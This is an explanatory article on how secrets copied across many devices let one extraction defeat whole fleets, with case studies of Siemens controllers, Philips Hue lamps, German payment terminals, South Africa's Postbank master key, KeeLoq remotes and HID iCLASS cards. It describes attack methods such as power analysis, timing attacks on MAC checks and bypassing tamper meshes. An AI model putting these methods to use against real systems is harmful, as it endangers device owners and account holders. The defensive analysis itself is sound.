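# Shared secrets in deployed AI safeguards: how one extracted copy can defeat them all

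## What a shared secret is and why many copies weaken it

A shared secret is a value that must stay hidden for a safeguard to work and that more than one endpoint holds in identical form. An endpoint is any device, server, app or model copy that holds a secret or relies on it, such as a door reader, a payment card, a smart lamp or a machine in a data centre. Shared secrets keep being used because they are cheap and simple, but anyone who gets the value out of one endpoint can use it against all the others. Extraction means getting the value out by any method.

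Several safeguards on AI systems also rely on secret values. Text watermarking uses a key, a camera that authenticates its photographs uses a signing key, and a developer may lock some of a model's abilities behind a password. Whether these safeguards share the weakness of older systems depends on how many copies of the secret exist and what each copy can be used for. The mechanism is easiest to see in locks, lamps and factory controllers.

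Cryptographic standards use "shared secret" more narrowly. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, reserve the term for a value that two parties compute together at the start of an exchange and then turn into keys. They also list the number of copies of a key, and the number of network nodes that hold it, among the factors that affect how long it should stay in service.

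### Keys, cards and readers

An office building might have 200 doors, each with an electronic reader, and 5,000 staff with cards. In the simplest design, every card and reader holds the same symmetric key, which is used both to perform an operation and to undo or check it. When someone holds up a card, the reader sends it a random number. The card encrypts the number and returns the result, which the reader compares with its own calculation. The key itself is never transmitted, but the building now contains 5,200 copies of it, and anyone who extracts one can make a card that opens every door.

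The operator can do better by giving each card its own key. It keeps a master key, meaning a key from which a computer can derive many others, and runs it together with each card's serial number through a one-way function. The result is a diversified key, good for that card alone:

K(card) = f(master key, serial number)

The card now sends its serial number, the reader recomputes the card's key from the master key, and the exchange goes on as before. Someone who takes a card apart can imitate only that card, and the operator can bar its serial number. The card's key can't be used to work out the master key, because the function runs only one way. Diversification has therefore removed the shared secret from the 5,000 cards, but all 200 readers still hold the master key, and a copy extracted from any one of them can be used to open every door.

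Public-key cryptography can remove the secrets from the readers as well. Each party has a private key, which it keeps to itself, and a public key, which anyone may have. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Each card signs the reader's random number with its own private key, then hands over its public key in a certificate that the operator has signed. The reader needs to store only the operator's public key to check both signatures, so a thief who dismantles it finds nothing that would help to forge a card.

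The operator still has to protect its own signing key, which is more valuable than any card, but it needs only one copy in one guarded place. Organisations often keep such keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes with a key on request and does not release it. Barker and Barker say that keys in readable form should be kept only in physically protected containers, among which they include these modules. A module makes a key hard to copy, but it protects less against someone who has taken over a computer with permission to send it requests, since that person can have things signed for as long as the access lasts.

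Public-key cryptography doesn't help if the maker copies the private key into many devices. In 2013 Siemens introduced it into its SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers, which run industrial machinery, and built a global private key into them. According to Siemens, an offline attack on a single controller could reveal the private key of its whole product family, a flaw that scores 9.3 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. The private key was a shared secret, and the risk from a shared secret depends on how many endpoints hold it, whatever the algorithm.

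### Why designers copy secrets

Siemens explains that practical ways to manage and distribute keys did not exist for industrial control systems at the time, and that it could not justify the extra work for its customers. It weighed the remaining risk and chose fixed keys, a decision it now doubts.

Manufacturing also encourages shared secrets, because a production line runs fastest when every unit is identical, and a unique key makes each unit different. Intagliata's *Remote Door Controls Are Car Security Flaw* reports a researcher's account of how Volkswagen kept putting the same secrets into its cars until millions shared them. Sometimes devices end up sharing a key without anyone deciding that they should. Meshtastic, a software project that turns small radios into a messaging network, had its devices generate their own keys the first time they started up. Hackaday's *This Week in Security*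 (2025) reports that one vendor installed the software on a single device, let it start once, copied the contents of its memory as a "golden image", and wrote that image to every other device in the production run, so they all left the factory with the same private key. The project learned of this from a customer who had bought two devices and noticed that their keys matched.

Products from different companies can also share keys. eWEEK quotes a note in which the vulnerability centre CERT traced identical keys in several vendors' products to common development kits and to firmware from internet providers. In the same article, Tod Beardsley of the security firm Rapid7 says that makers of cheap, low-margin devices find it hard to generate a unique key for each unit.

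Another reason is that many endpoints have to decide on their own. A battery-powered door lock with no network connection cannot ask a server whether a card is genuine, so it must hold whatever the check requires, which under a symmetric scheme is the key. MITRE's *TID-212*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes the same problem with firmware, a device's built-in software. Some devices use a symmetric secret to check that an update comes from the manufacturer, and makers often put the same secret in many or all devices of a model. An attacker who extracts it from one device can fabricate an update that all the others accept. The false update may permanently disable a device, plant lasting malicious code in it, or open it up for study so that the attacker can look for flaws to exploit remotely. MITRE notes that even a shared secret is better than accepting updates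 without any check.

Compatibility between vendors is perhaps the strongest reason for sharing a secret. A lamp from one company should work with another company's controller the first time they connect. *IoT Goes Nuclear*, by Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, explains that the lighting standard ZigBee Light Link solved this by storing the same secret master key in every certified product. When a new lamp joins a home network, the controller encrypts the network's key with a value derived from the master key and two random numbers that the devices have just exchanged unencrypted. The organisation behind the standard gave the master key only to members who were developing certified products, but it leaked in 2015 and ended up online. Anyone who has the master key and intercepts the messages sent when a lamp joins can recover the network's key.

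### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Opponents capture equipment, bribe staff and take software apart, so they will learn the design sooner or later. Replacing a design is slow and expensive, while a key is short and easy to change.

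A shared secret technically passes this test because only the key is hidden, but it tends not to serve the test's purpose. If a maker has burned one key into a million lamps, changing it costs about as much as changing the design would have. A fixed, copied key also breaks Kerckhoffs's less often quoted rule that correspondents must be able to change the key at will.

### How secrets get out

The most direct way to extract a secret is to read it from the device's memory. Chips have debugging connections for use during development, and if the manufacturer leaves them enabled, anyone with physical access to the device can copy what it stores. The chipmaker Microchip lists insecure flash memory, working memory and debugging interfaces as places where keys leak. It also warns of fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or timing at the right moment to make it malfunction.

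A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as power use or timing, that reveals the secret in use. For example, a chip draws slightly more or less current depending on the bits it handles. An attacker can record the current while the chip processes many blocks of data. She then guesses one byte of the key, works out how the current would have varied if the guess were right, and compares that with the recording. She does this for all 256 possible values of the byte, and the correct one fits best. Repeating this for all sixteen bytes recovers a 128-bit key after about 4,000 guesses, while a blind search would need up to 2^128.

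Ronen and colleagues used this method, correlation power analysis, on Philips Hue smart lamps. All lamps, at least those of one product type, used the same key to encrypt and authenticate firmware. The researchers extracted it within a few days with equipment costing a few hundred dollars, without breaking into the chip's protected memory or ever seeing a genuine update for that chip. Philips had used a standard, sound algorithm, but this did not prevent the extraction.

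Cryptanalysis attacks the algorithm itself and can work without a device to examine. Some deployed algorithms are weak enough for this to succeed. Intagliata reports that the team that studied Volkswagen's remotes also used cryptanalysis to break into more than a dozen cars of other makes. Cryptanalysis is usually the least promising route against a well-chosen algorithm. Barker and Barker remark that an adversary may need less time and money to penetrate the system that holds a key than to attack the cryptography.

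The people and companies who legitimately hold a secret can also leak it. MITRE's *CWE-1273* covers the credentials that unlock a chip's hidden test functions. If one firm designs the chip, another fabricates it and a third assembles and tests it, all three need the unlock key, and some may guard it much less carefully than others. In the entry's example, a foundry that serves many chip designers mistakenly sends one client's credentials to another client's team, which has no reason to guard them and eventually lets them leak. The entry recommends sharing credentials with as few parties as possible and making them specific to each part where feasible.

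Special hardware makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. MITRE's *TID-214* covers the theft of keys from roots of trust, including purpose-built security chips. Roots of trust are the components that the rest of a device relies on to check its software.

Each new copy of a secret gives an attacker another device to target through memory readout or side channels, or another person who might handle the secret carelessly. Cryptanalysis of a sound algorithm, however, stays about as hard whether ten devices hold the key or ten million.

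### The chance that one copy leaks

Let p be the chance that any given endpoint loses its copy in a year, and let n be the number of endpoints. One endpoint keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p. If the endpoints are independent, all n keep it safe with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance that at least one copy leaks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on the product np. The table uses p = 0.0001, or one endpoint in ten thousand per year. Its last two columns give the expected number of endpoints that an attacker can impersonate or subvert at the end of the year, first if all endpoints share a key and then if each has its own.

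| Endpoints (n) | Chance of at least one leak | Expected number exposed, one shared key | Expected number exposed, separate keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 95 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6,321 | 1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 99,995 | 10 |

Separate keys limit the damage from a leak but do not make one less likely. In a fleet of 100,000, some key will almost certainly leak either way. Separate keys limit the exposure to about ten endpoints, whereas a shared key exposes practically the whole fleet.

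Better protection for each endpoint is of limited help in a large fleet. To reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 100,000 devices to 1%, the owner would have to lower p to about one in ten million, a thousand times better than the already optimistic figure in the table. Keeping the same key for longer raises the risk in the same way as adding devices. A thousand devices that keep the same key for ten years have the same 63% risk as ten thousand devices that keep it for one year.

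The formula assumes that devices fail independently, which is often a poor assumption. Endpoints of the same model have the same chip and software, and usually the same mistakes. If every device failed together in one year out of 10,000 and none failed otherwise, each would still have p = 0.0001, but the chance of a leak somewhere would also be 0.0001, far below the formula's answer. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, compares two kinds of risk that insurers know. Burglaries and house fires strike different houses at different times, while a flood or an earthquake hits everyone in the neighbourhood or no one. He argues that computers are moving society from the first kind of risk to the second. More importantly here, he adds that attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and adjust. They also pick which endpoint to attack.

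This makes the formula wrong in the opposite direction. A figure like one in ten thousand might describe devices in their owners' homes that an attacker reaches only by chance, but not a lamp that the attacker has bought. She can work on it for as long as she likes, and if she ruins it she can buy another. If extraction is possible at a price she will pay, p for that lamp is close to 1, and n hardly matters because she needs only one copy on sale. The formula is still useful for endpoints that outsiders cannot buy or borrow, such as servers in guarded buildings. Even there, p will vary from site to site, and the attacker will look for the worst-run one.

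### What an attack costs

Three costs are worth keeping apart. Let R be the cost of finding out how to extract a key from this design, E the cost of carrying out the extraction on one endpoint, and c the cost of using the extracted key against one target. Attacking n targets then costs

R + E + n·c with one shared key, and

R + n·(E + c) with separate keys.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the research costs $20,000, each extraction $500 and each use $1, and that there are 100,000 targets. With a shared key, the attacker spends $120,500, or about $1.20 per target. With separate keys, she spends about $50 million, or just over $500 per target. If each successful attack brings in $10, she can profit only when the key is shared.

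The shared design is even easier to break for everyone who comes after the first attacker. Once somebody publishes the key, as happened with ZigBee Light Link, R and E fall to zero for them. Schneier makes the same point about attack software, which lets people without the skill carry out the attack.

Using an extracted key on many devices can also take little effort. The Hue firmware key let Ronen and colleagues write firmware that any Hue lamp of that type would accept. A separate bug in the lamps' radio software let them take over a lamp from much farther away than the few centimetres the standard intended. Together, the key and the bug would allow a worm in which each infected lamp reprograms its neighbours. They estimated that if about 15,000 lamps were scattered at random over Paris, one infected lamp could set off a chain reaction across the city, and judged that Paris almost certainly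 had more lamps than that. In their own tests, they changed only the version label. The worm would also depend on the radio bug, because a key is useful only against devices its holder can reach. But if each lamp had had its own firmware key, an infected lamp could not have produced an update that its neighbours would accept.

Schneier calls such an event a class break, meaning an attack that, once found, works against every system of the same design. In his example, picking a mechanical door lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not open the next, but a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make a card for every door. A shared secret is only one way to get a class break, so separate keys offer limited protection. If all devices leak their separate keys through the same flaw, the attacker incurs R only once, though she still incurs E for each device.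 E is a serious obstacle if she has to buy or steal a device, solder wires to it and record its power use. If she can read keys over the internet with a script, E is close to nothing, and separate keys give the defender little except time to patch.

### Four questions for any safeguard

Barker and Barker recommend designing a system so that the loss of a single key exposes as little data as possible. To judge how close a given safeguard comes to that, it helps to ask four things about it:

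1. Where does the secret sit?
2. What does one copy give its holder elsewhere?
3. Can anyone notice a leak and cut it off?
4. Can the owner replace the secret?

Siemens put the same global private key in every controller of a family, and those controllers sat in factories that Siemens does not run. According to Siemens, an attacker with the key and access to a controller's project files could read the passwords and keys inside them. With the key and access to the network, an attacker could also read and alter the traffic between a controller and the screens that operators use. A key copied from one controller was therefore useful at any plant with the same family, though the attacker still needed access to the project files or the network there.

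A leak is hard to notice because the extraction happens offline, on a device the attacker holds, and nothing changes at any other plant. Siemens said it knew of no related incidents, but that is weak reassurance for this sort of attack. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind. A leak is even harder to contain. Revocation, which tells verifiers to stop accepting a particular key or certificate, works well when the key belongs to one endpoint. When every legitimate controller uses the same key as the attacker, rejecting that key shuts out everyone.

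The remaining option is rotation, which means replacing the key at every endpoint that uses it. Barker and Barker call the cost of changing keys "painfully high" in some systems, for example when there are a very large number of keys whose holders are spread over many places and organisations. A new shared secret is also as likely to be exposed as the old one was, starting from the day it is deployed. Siemens took the better course and gave each device its own password, with standard internet encryption for the traffic. Besides installing new firmware on a controller, each customer had to update the controller's configuration in the engineering software and load it onto the controller again.

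## Payment systems that shared one key

German shops had 784,000 active terminals for Girocard, the national debit-card scheme, in 2015, according to cards Karten cartes' *Zahl der Girocard-Terminals weiter gestiegen* (2016). In December of that year, the Berlin security firm SRLabs announced that many of them held the same secret keys. SRLabs' *Outdated payment protocols expose customers and merchants* (2015) attributes the failure of both of the country's main payment protocols to these shared keys. As with Siemens's controllers, the keys were stored in equipment the maker no longer controlled, but here a thief could use a copied key to steal money directly.

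### How a German card payment worked

A payment involved two protocols. Under ZVT, the cash register told the terminal how much to charge. Under Poseidon, the terminal then contacted a payment processor, a company that connects shops to banks, and the answer came back by the same route. ZVT dates from when a serial cable joined the register and the terminal. By 2015 most shops ran it over their local network, and some of the traffic was unencrypted. Nohl, Bräunlein and Dexter attacked both protocols on stage, using real terminals, in their December 2015 conference talk *Shopshifting*.

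The ZVT attack requires access to the shop's network, which a hotel guest may have if the front desk uses the same Wi-Fi. The attacker reroutes messages between the register and the terminal through his computer. When the register requests a payment, he holds the request back and tells the terminal to read a card. The customer sees the usual prompt and inserts the card, and the terminal sends the attacker the card's magnetic stripe data. ZVT required no key for this. He can then send a real payment request with the stripe data filled in, and the sale goes through.

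Terminals had stronger protection for the PIN. Each contained a hardware security module that controlled the keypad and screen. The module encrypted the PIN for the processor, so the rest of the terminal never handled it unencrypted. But ZVT also had a command that displayed any text and returned whatever the customer typed. If the text was "please enter PIN", the command would return the PIN unencrypted. The module therefore accepted the command only with a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from the message and a secret key. Checking a MAC requires the same key as making one, so each terminal held that key, and it was the same across terminals.

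### One weak model against all the others

The researchers got a valid MAC without learning the key. One model's module compared a submitted MAC with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first mismatch, so a correct first byte delayed the answer by about five processor cycles. Bräunlein tried all 256 values for the first byte, kept the one that took longest to answer, and went on to the next byte. This method takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses for an eight-byte MAC, compared with up to 2^64 for blind guessing, though each guess may need repeated measurements. SRLabs pointed out that a MAC from the flawed module also worked on more secure models, because they used the same key.

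Dexter got the same result by physically opening the module. A fine metal mesh lined the module's cap, and cutting it should have erased the keys. He pushed a flattened syringe needle under the cap, short-circuited the tamper detector's power supply and opened the module while it was still running. He then submitted his text with a deliberately wrong MAC, halted the processor and read the correct MAC from its memory. After some preparation, this took about an hour. Nohl said the attack did not depend on this step, which he included to show that a shared key isn't safe in security modules that a maker distributes by the hundreds of thousands.

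Accounts differ on how many terminals shared a key. CIO's *Poor security decisions expose payment terminals to mass fraud* reports that most German terminals had the same signing key regardless of manufacturer, while Motherboard describes a key shared by all of one payment processor's terminals. In either case, an attacker could buy an old, vulnerable model on eBay and use what they learned from it to attack newer ones.

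### Impostor terminals

Poseidon failed in a simpler way. During setup, a terminal sent its ID to the processor, which replied with that merchant's configuration, encrypted with a key held in the terminal's security module. Many terminals shared the same key instead of each having its own, so the processor could distinguish them only by ID, and a terminal that sent another's ID could decrypt the reply meant for that terminal.

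Shops print the ID on every receipt, and processors assigned the IDs in sequence, so anyone with one receipt could guess thousands more. The attacker also needed a service password. Each processor used the same password on all its terminals, and the researchers found it in internal documents on the internet. The last item was a network port number, and the attacker could try all 100 or so. The team bought about three used terminals on eBay for seven euros.

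On stage, Nohl's team gave a second-hand terminal the identity of a merchant's terminal. It printed a 15-euro phone voucher at the merchant's expense and then issued a 100-euro refund. Refunds did not have to match an earlier purchase and could go to any bank account. The merchant's own terminal kept working throughout. An attacker could script the procedure over the internet and repeat it for one terminal ID after another. Nohl told Motherboard that his team could impersonate every one of the couple of hundred thousand terminals belonging to one processor, TeleCash.

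In this attack, the shared key never left the security module, which worked correctly for whoever had typed in the ID. Extraction-proof hardware would not have helped, because the attacker only had to own a terminal that held the key.

An attacker on the shop's network could also use the shared service password to reassign the shop's terminal to his own merchant account, so that the day's takings went to him. He could then put the shop's name back on the receipts so that they still looked right.

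Public-key cryptography would have fixed ZVT even without a separate key for each terminal. Terminals only needed to check who had sent a command, and they could all have done that with the same public key. Poseidon needed separate keys because each terminal had to prove its own identity. A private key copied into every terminal would have been as useless for this as the shared symmetric key.

### The response in Germany

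Reuters quoted a spokesman for the savings banks' association, which responded on behalf of all German banks, as saying that the attacks were only theoretically possible. He said the card system had relied entirely on chip and PIN since 2012, and that attacks on magnetic stripes did not work on chip cards. This addresses only part of the problem, because terminals still accepted stripes from cards without a chip. According to CIO, Nohl pointed out that a thief could change the one bit on a cloned stripe that marks the card as having a chip. The refund attack also did not involve a customer's card at all. Nohl said he had made scores of small transfers through different terminals and banks to show that the threat was real.

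The association of electronic cash network operators took the findings more seriously and advised manufacturers to update terminals or replace old ones. Manufacturers told SRLabs that they had not seen such fraud outside the laboratory but were working on the issue.

Nohl and colleagues proposed that merchants first switch off functions they did not need, such as card refunds and phone vouchers, and that processors then give each terminal its own key. Both protocols already had a way to replace keys remotely, though the processors' servers would need changes. If a processor sent out individual keys after criminals had cloned its terminals, it might give valid keys to the clones. Some payment systems go further than one key per terminal and use a new key for every transaction, a scheme known as DUKPT.

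It is unclear whether the processors later issued individual keys. About 300,000 of the terminals in use in 2015 were due for withdrawal by the end of 2017, according to cards Karten cartes. This was unrelated to the keys; the terminals could not take an update that let customers choose between payment methods. Newer hardware might have removed the timing flaw, but the Poseidon weakness would have remained if the new terminals received the old key.

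### A master key stolen from inside a bank

Postbank, the banking arm of the South African Post Office, held its master key centrally. In 2018 somebody printed the key in readable form at a data centre in Pretoria, and employees stole it, according to internal reports described in the Sunday Times' *Postbank forced to replace 12-million bank cards after employees steal 'master key'* (2020). The bank recorded about 25,000 fraudulent transactions, which took R56 million (about $3.2 million) from social grant recipients.

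ITWeb's *Postbank to replace 12m bank cards after security breach* (2020) reports that the 36-digit key let its holder read and rewrite account balances and change data on any of the bank's 12 million cards. FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* adds that the key could generate codes for customers' cards. A key alone does not normally give access to a bank's ledger, so the claim about balances probably assumes a thief who already had access to the bank's computers.

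The dates are also uncertain. ITWeb reports that the fraud began in March 2018, but GroundUp's *Postbank security breach highlights SASSA’s failures* says the key was printed in July 2018, while the data centre was being moved. If both are right, some of the fraud happened before the key was printed. FinTech Futures reports that the thieves used the key from March to December 2019, which fits the July date better.

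Storing a bank's master key centrally keeps it out of customers' cards, so nobody can get it by buying a card and taking it apart. But the people who run the data centre can still get at it, and a stolen copy exposes as much of the system as a stolen key shared by every endpoint would. Banks usually guard against insiders by splitting such a key into parts, giving each part to a different person and joining them only inside a hardware security module, but a printout of the whole key defeats this protection.

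### Static and dynamic authentication in chip cards

A shop terminal with no connection to the bank must still check whether a chip card is genuine, and giving it the bank's master key would put a copy in every shop. EMV, the chip-card standard that began with Europay, Mastercard and Visa, avoided this with public-key signatures.

The cheapest version was static data authentication. When the bank issued a card, it signed fixed details such as the account number and expiry date with its private key, and stored the details and signature on the chip. The terminal read both and checked the signature with the bank's public key, so the terminal held no secret that a thief could steal.

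However, the signature was the same every time, and any reader could get it from the card. A criminal could copy the signature and the card's details onto a blank programmable chip, and the signature would still be valid. Many offline terminals also relied on the card to check the PIN, so the criminal could program the clone to accept any PIN. The industry called these clones "yes cards". They worked only offline because, when a terminal contacted the bank, the bank expected a code computed with a symmetric key that the genuine chip did not reveal, and the clone could not supply it.

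Static authentication did not depend on a secret shared between cards, so a criminal had to read each card he wanted to clone. Its weakness was that he could replay the card's proof of identity.

Dynamic data authentication gives each card its own private key, which stays inside the chip. As in the public-key design for door cards, the card signs a fresh random number from the terminal and sends a certificate, here signed by the bank. A thief who records this exchange cannot reuse it, because the terminal sends a new random number each time. To clone the card, he must extract its private key, which does not let him clone any other card. The chips cost more because they had to perform public-key calculations. In a later version, combined data authentication, the card also signs details of the transaction, so a device hidden between the card and terminal cannot alter the rest of the exchange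 after the genuine card has authenticated itself.

Weak cryptography can expose a chip's data even if the chip has its own keys. In August 2025 Sony confirmed a weakness in some older chips of its contactless card system FeliCa. According to Sony's *Regarding Vulnerability Report on Some Models of FeliCa IC Chips* (2025), an outside report had identified operations that could allow someone to read and alter the data on them. JVN's *Vulnerability in certain IC chips of contactless IC card "FeliCa"* (2026), a July 2026 advisory from Japan's public vulnerability database, covers certain chips shipped in or before 2017. It attributes the flaw to a missing cryptographic step and rates its severity 6.8 or 7.0 out of 10, depending on the version of the scale, for an attacker with physical access to the card. Neither the advisory nor Sony's notice establishes that different cards shared keys.

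### Noticing a leak and paying for recovery

The German attacks left few traces. An attacker could work out a MAC on his own terminal, where no bank would see it. In the PIN demonstration, the receipt read "ELV offline" instead of "Girocard", but few customers would notice, and in shops where the register prints the receipts, the attacker could correct the line. A merchant whose terminal was being impersonated would see nothing wrong until the account statement arrived. The processor was more likely to notice, for instance from an unusual run of refunds, but its cryptographic checks would all succeed.

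An unnoticed leak can also leave customers paying for thefts, because a bank that assumes a PIN can leak only through its owner's carelessness will refuse their claims. Reuters reported little evidence that criminals were using the German techniques, though Nohl thought they might explain some PIN thefts that customers had complained of. At Postbank, the thefts went unnoticed for months, according to Finextra.

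Postbank estimated internally that replacing the cards would cost R1 billion (about $58 million), which is roughly R83 per card and some 18 times what the thieves took. The bank had to replace every card it had generated with the stolen key, even those that no one had misused.

A later key failure at the same bank shows how slow replacement can be. GroundUp's *New deadline for phase-out of SASSA Gold Cards* reports that a breach in 2021 compromised the key behind the gold cards Postbank used to pay social grants. The article does not link this breach to the 2018 printout. The central bank ordered Postbank to replace the cards by March 2025, but Postbank missed the deadline. About 450,000 were still in use when the central bank gave it another 15 months. Postbank's chief executive said that it could issue 500,000 cards a month but that not all customers had come to collect them. Shutting off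 the old cards at once would have protected the payment system but cut poor people off from their income, so the central bank let the cards keep working and said it had contained the risk of fraud.

The final deadline was 31 August 2026, when nearly 70,000 people still had no new card, according to Ramakgolo (2026) in *Monday Deadline*. Their September grants would still reach their accounts, but they could not withdraw the money until they had switched, according to SAnews' *SASSA gold card migration deadline today* (2026).

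## Door, card and car-key systems that shared one key

Like the offline door lock in the first section, a garage door or a parked car has to recognise its users offline, and makers have often put the same secret in every unit. KeeLoq, a system for remote controls, failed even though its designers gave each remote its own key.

### KeeLoq remotes

KeeLoq, a cipher that Microchip builds into chips for remote controls, uses a 64-bit key. Each remote keeps a counter. When someone presses a button, the remote adds one to the counter, encrypts it together with a code for that button and a short fixed value, and broadcasts the result with its unencrypted serial number. The receiver decrypts the message and checks that the fixed value is right and that the counter has moved forward. Replaying a recorded message fails because its count is no longer new.

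The remote and the receiver need the same key for this. KeeLoq uses diversified keys, as the office's door cards do, and computes each one with the KeeLoq cipher from the remote's serial number and a master key called the manufacturer key. The factory computes each remote's key and writes it into the remote, which never needs the manufacturer key. The receiver does need it, because a homeowner may buy a spare remote years after the door was installed, and the receiver has to accept it without help from the factory. The owner switches the receiver to a learning mode and presses the button on the new remote. The receiver then reads the serial number and computes the matching key. To do this for any remote, every receiver must hold the manufacturer key.

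In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (2008), Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues attacked both the remote and the receiver with power analysis, the side-channel method that later exposed the Hue lamps' firmware key. They recovered a remote's key in a few minutes from only ten power traces, which are recordings of the chip's power use. But this attack requires possession of the remote and yields only that remote's key.

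The receiver was harder to attack. *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* (Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2009) reports that recovering the manufacturer key took about 10,000 traces. About 1,000 were enough for the first few bits, but receivers run KeeLoq as a program on a general-purpose chip, and the traces drifted out of step with one another as the calculation went on.

The team then noticed that the program took longer for some data than for others, and used this to develop a simpler attack that recovers the manufacturer key from a single trace. The whole project had taken about two years. Paar and colleagues recall spending a surprisingly long time at the start wondering why nothing worked, a delay that anyone repeating the attack could avoid.

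An attacker who has the manufacturer key doesn't need physical access to the victim's remote. Eisenbarth and colleagues cloned remotes from a distance after intercepting at most two messages. The attacker uses the manufacturer key and the serial number in a message to derive the remote's key, then decrypts the rest of the message to get the fixed value and the current count. They point out that specialists can do the difficult part and leave the cloning to others. In the cost formula from the first section, the specialists' research and extraction therefore count only once, and each burglar adds only the radio equipment and the waiting time.

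They also used the attack to lock out a legitimate user. A KeeLoq receiver normally accepts a count up to 16 ahead of the last one. If the count is further ahead, by up to about 32,000, the receiver requires a second press. It ignores any other count as a possible replay. Someone who can produce valid messages can therefore advance the receiver's count so far that it ignores the owner's remote.

### HID iCLASS cards

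Office cards are different because a central computer usually decides who may enter. HID Global, a US maker of access-control systems, introduced its iCLASS contactless card in 2002 to replace an older card that had no cryptography. According to HID, it had sold more than 300 million by 2012. *Dismantling iClass and iClass Elite* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2012) lists an airport in Mexico City and the US naval base at Pearl Harbor among the users.

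Each iCLASS card has its own "diversified" key, derived from a master key. iCLASS Standard, the ordinary version, used the same master key for all cards worldwide, and every reader stored it. Customers could pay more for the Elite programme, also known as High Security, which gave their site its own master key.

*Heart of Darkness* (Meriac, 2010) describes how Meriac extracted the Standard keys from readers he had bought second-hand on eBay. He reached the reader's chip through an accessible programming connector on the back and got around the chip's copy protection. The readers shared both a master key for authentication and a second key that encrypted the data on the cards, a design he summed up as "break a single reader once and enter anywhere".

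An attacker who has the shared key still has to copy the card of someone with access, or learn a valid number. After a reader accepts a card, it sends the card's number and a site number to the central computer, which opens the door only if they match its records. Copying a card was easy. Meriac needed only the authentication key, because he could transfer the contents of one card to another without decrypting them. He used an ordinary desktop card writer, which HID's subsidiary brand sold in computer shops.

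Meriac withheld the keys to give customers time to move to High Security, which turned out to be poor protection. Two years later, he, Garcia and other researchers broke both versions of the card using equipment that cost about $200.

The attack on Standard required listening to one exchange between a genuine card and reader, then making about 4 million authentication attempts on the card. These attempts took less than six hours and revealed 24 of the key's 64 bits. A computer search then found the other 40 bits, completing the attack within a day.

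An attack on one card should have exposed only that card's key, but *Wirelessly Lockpicking a Smart Card Reader*, by Garcia, de Koning Gans and Verdult, showed that the last step of HID's key derivation function could be reversed, leaving four candidate inputs on average. Finding the master key from these was about as hard as breaking DES, an old standard cipher whose 56-bit key a specialised machine can find in a few days. An attacker could therefore start with the diversified key, which was derived for a single card, and recover the master key of every Standard system.

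Elite was much weaker. With 15 authentication attempts against a genuine reader and a short calculation, an attacker could recover the site's master key within five seconds. Each customer had a different key, so the damage stopped at that site, but an attacker could repeat the attack at another site with almost no effort. Separate master keys therefore gave Elite customers much less protection than they might have expected.

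HID had a second worldwide master key, which customers' developers could use to protect their own data on a card. The company gave it to any developer who signed a confidentiality agreement. The key later appeared in an online document, and the researchers could also extract it from publicly available software.

Replacement was slow. Nearly four years after Meriac published his findings, hackers at the DEF CON security conference in August 2014 showed that most HID cards were still trivial to read, modify and clone, according to Krebs on Security (2014).

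### Certified chips in the successor

HID had introduced a successor, iCLASS SE, in 2011. It stores its keys in secure elements, which are chips built to resist physical attack. These chips had passed a demanding independent security evaluation (Common Criteria EAL 5+). After seven years of research, Javadi, Draffen and Levy presented an attack that recovered keys from them in *High Intensity Deconstruction* (August 2024). They attributed the attack to a series of defects in hardware, firmware and software. A chip's certificate covers only the chip, but an attacker can also work through the products that are allowed to use it.

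HID had already warned customers that winter. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published two advisories based on the company's own reports. CISA's *HID Global Encoders* (2024) says that the devices that program cards could expose keys while writing a reader configuration card, which a technician holds up to a reader to change its settings. CISA's *HID Global Reader Configuration Cards* (2024) adds that someone close to a finished configuration card could extract the keys from it. Even if a building's readers were well protected, a technician's configuration card might hold another copy of the keys.

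Pavion's *HID Issue and Remediation v2* (2024), a customer sheet from an installation company, explains that a card forged with the standard keys works only where the central system has authorised its number. According to Pavion, an attacker who used the keys to forge a configuration card, and who also physically tampered with a reader, could make the reader accept less secure types of card or stop it working. CISA says that reading the number from one of HID's modern Seos cards is not enough to clone it, but if the reader also accepts an older type, an attacker may be able to put the number on an old card and use that.

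CISA rated the severity of the flaws 5.9 and 5.3 out of 10, while SecurityInfoWatch's *HID divulges vulnerabilities to its iCLASS SE CP1000 Encoder* reported a score of 7.2 for the encoder. CISA knew of no attacks at the time and said neither flaw was remotely exploitable. The problem extended beyond HID's own brand. Honeywell's *Security Notification SN 2024-01-31 01* (2024) covers its OmniClass readers and other companies' products that contain HID's card-reading module.

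HID's main remedy was to let customers on the standard key join Elite, which gives each customer a separate key, without paying the joining fee. They still had to update both their readers and their cards. HID also told them to stop readers from accepting configuration cards, either through a setting in newer firmware or, for other products, with a "Shield Card", and then to destroy their configuration cards, which held copies of the keys that nobody needed any more. HID's only advice to Elite customers who had kept their configuration cards safe was to remain careful.

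### Volkswagen remotes

Volkswagen did not give each remote its own cryptographic key. *Lock It and Still Lose It* (Garcia, Oswald and colleagues, 2016) is the research on these remotes that Intagliata reported. The researchers bought control units, the small computers that receive a remote's signal inside the car, and copied the firmware with standard programming tools, which gave them both the algorithms and the keys. They examined four generations of the system, which the group's VW, Audi, Seat and Škoda brands had used for almost 20 years.

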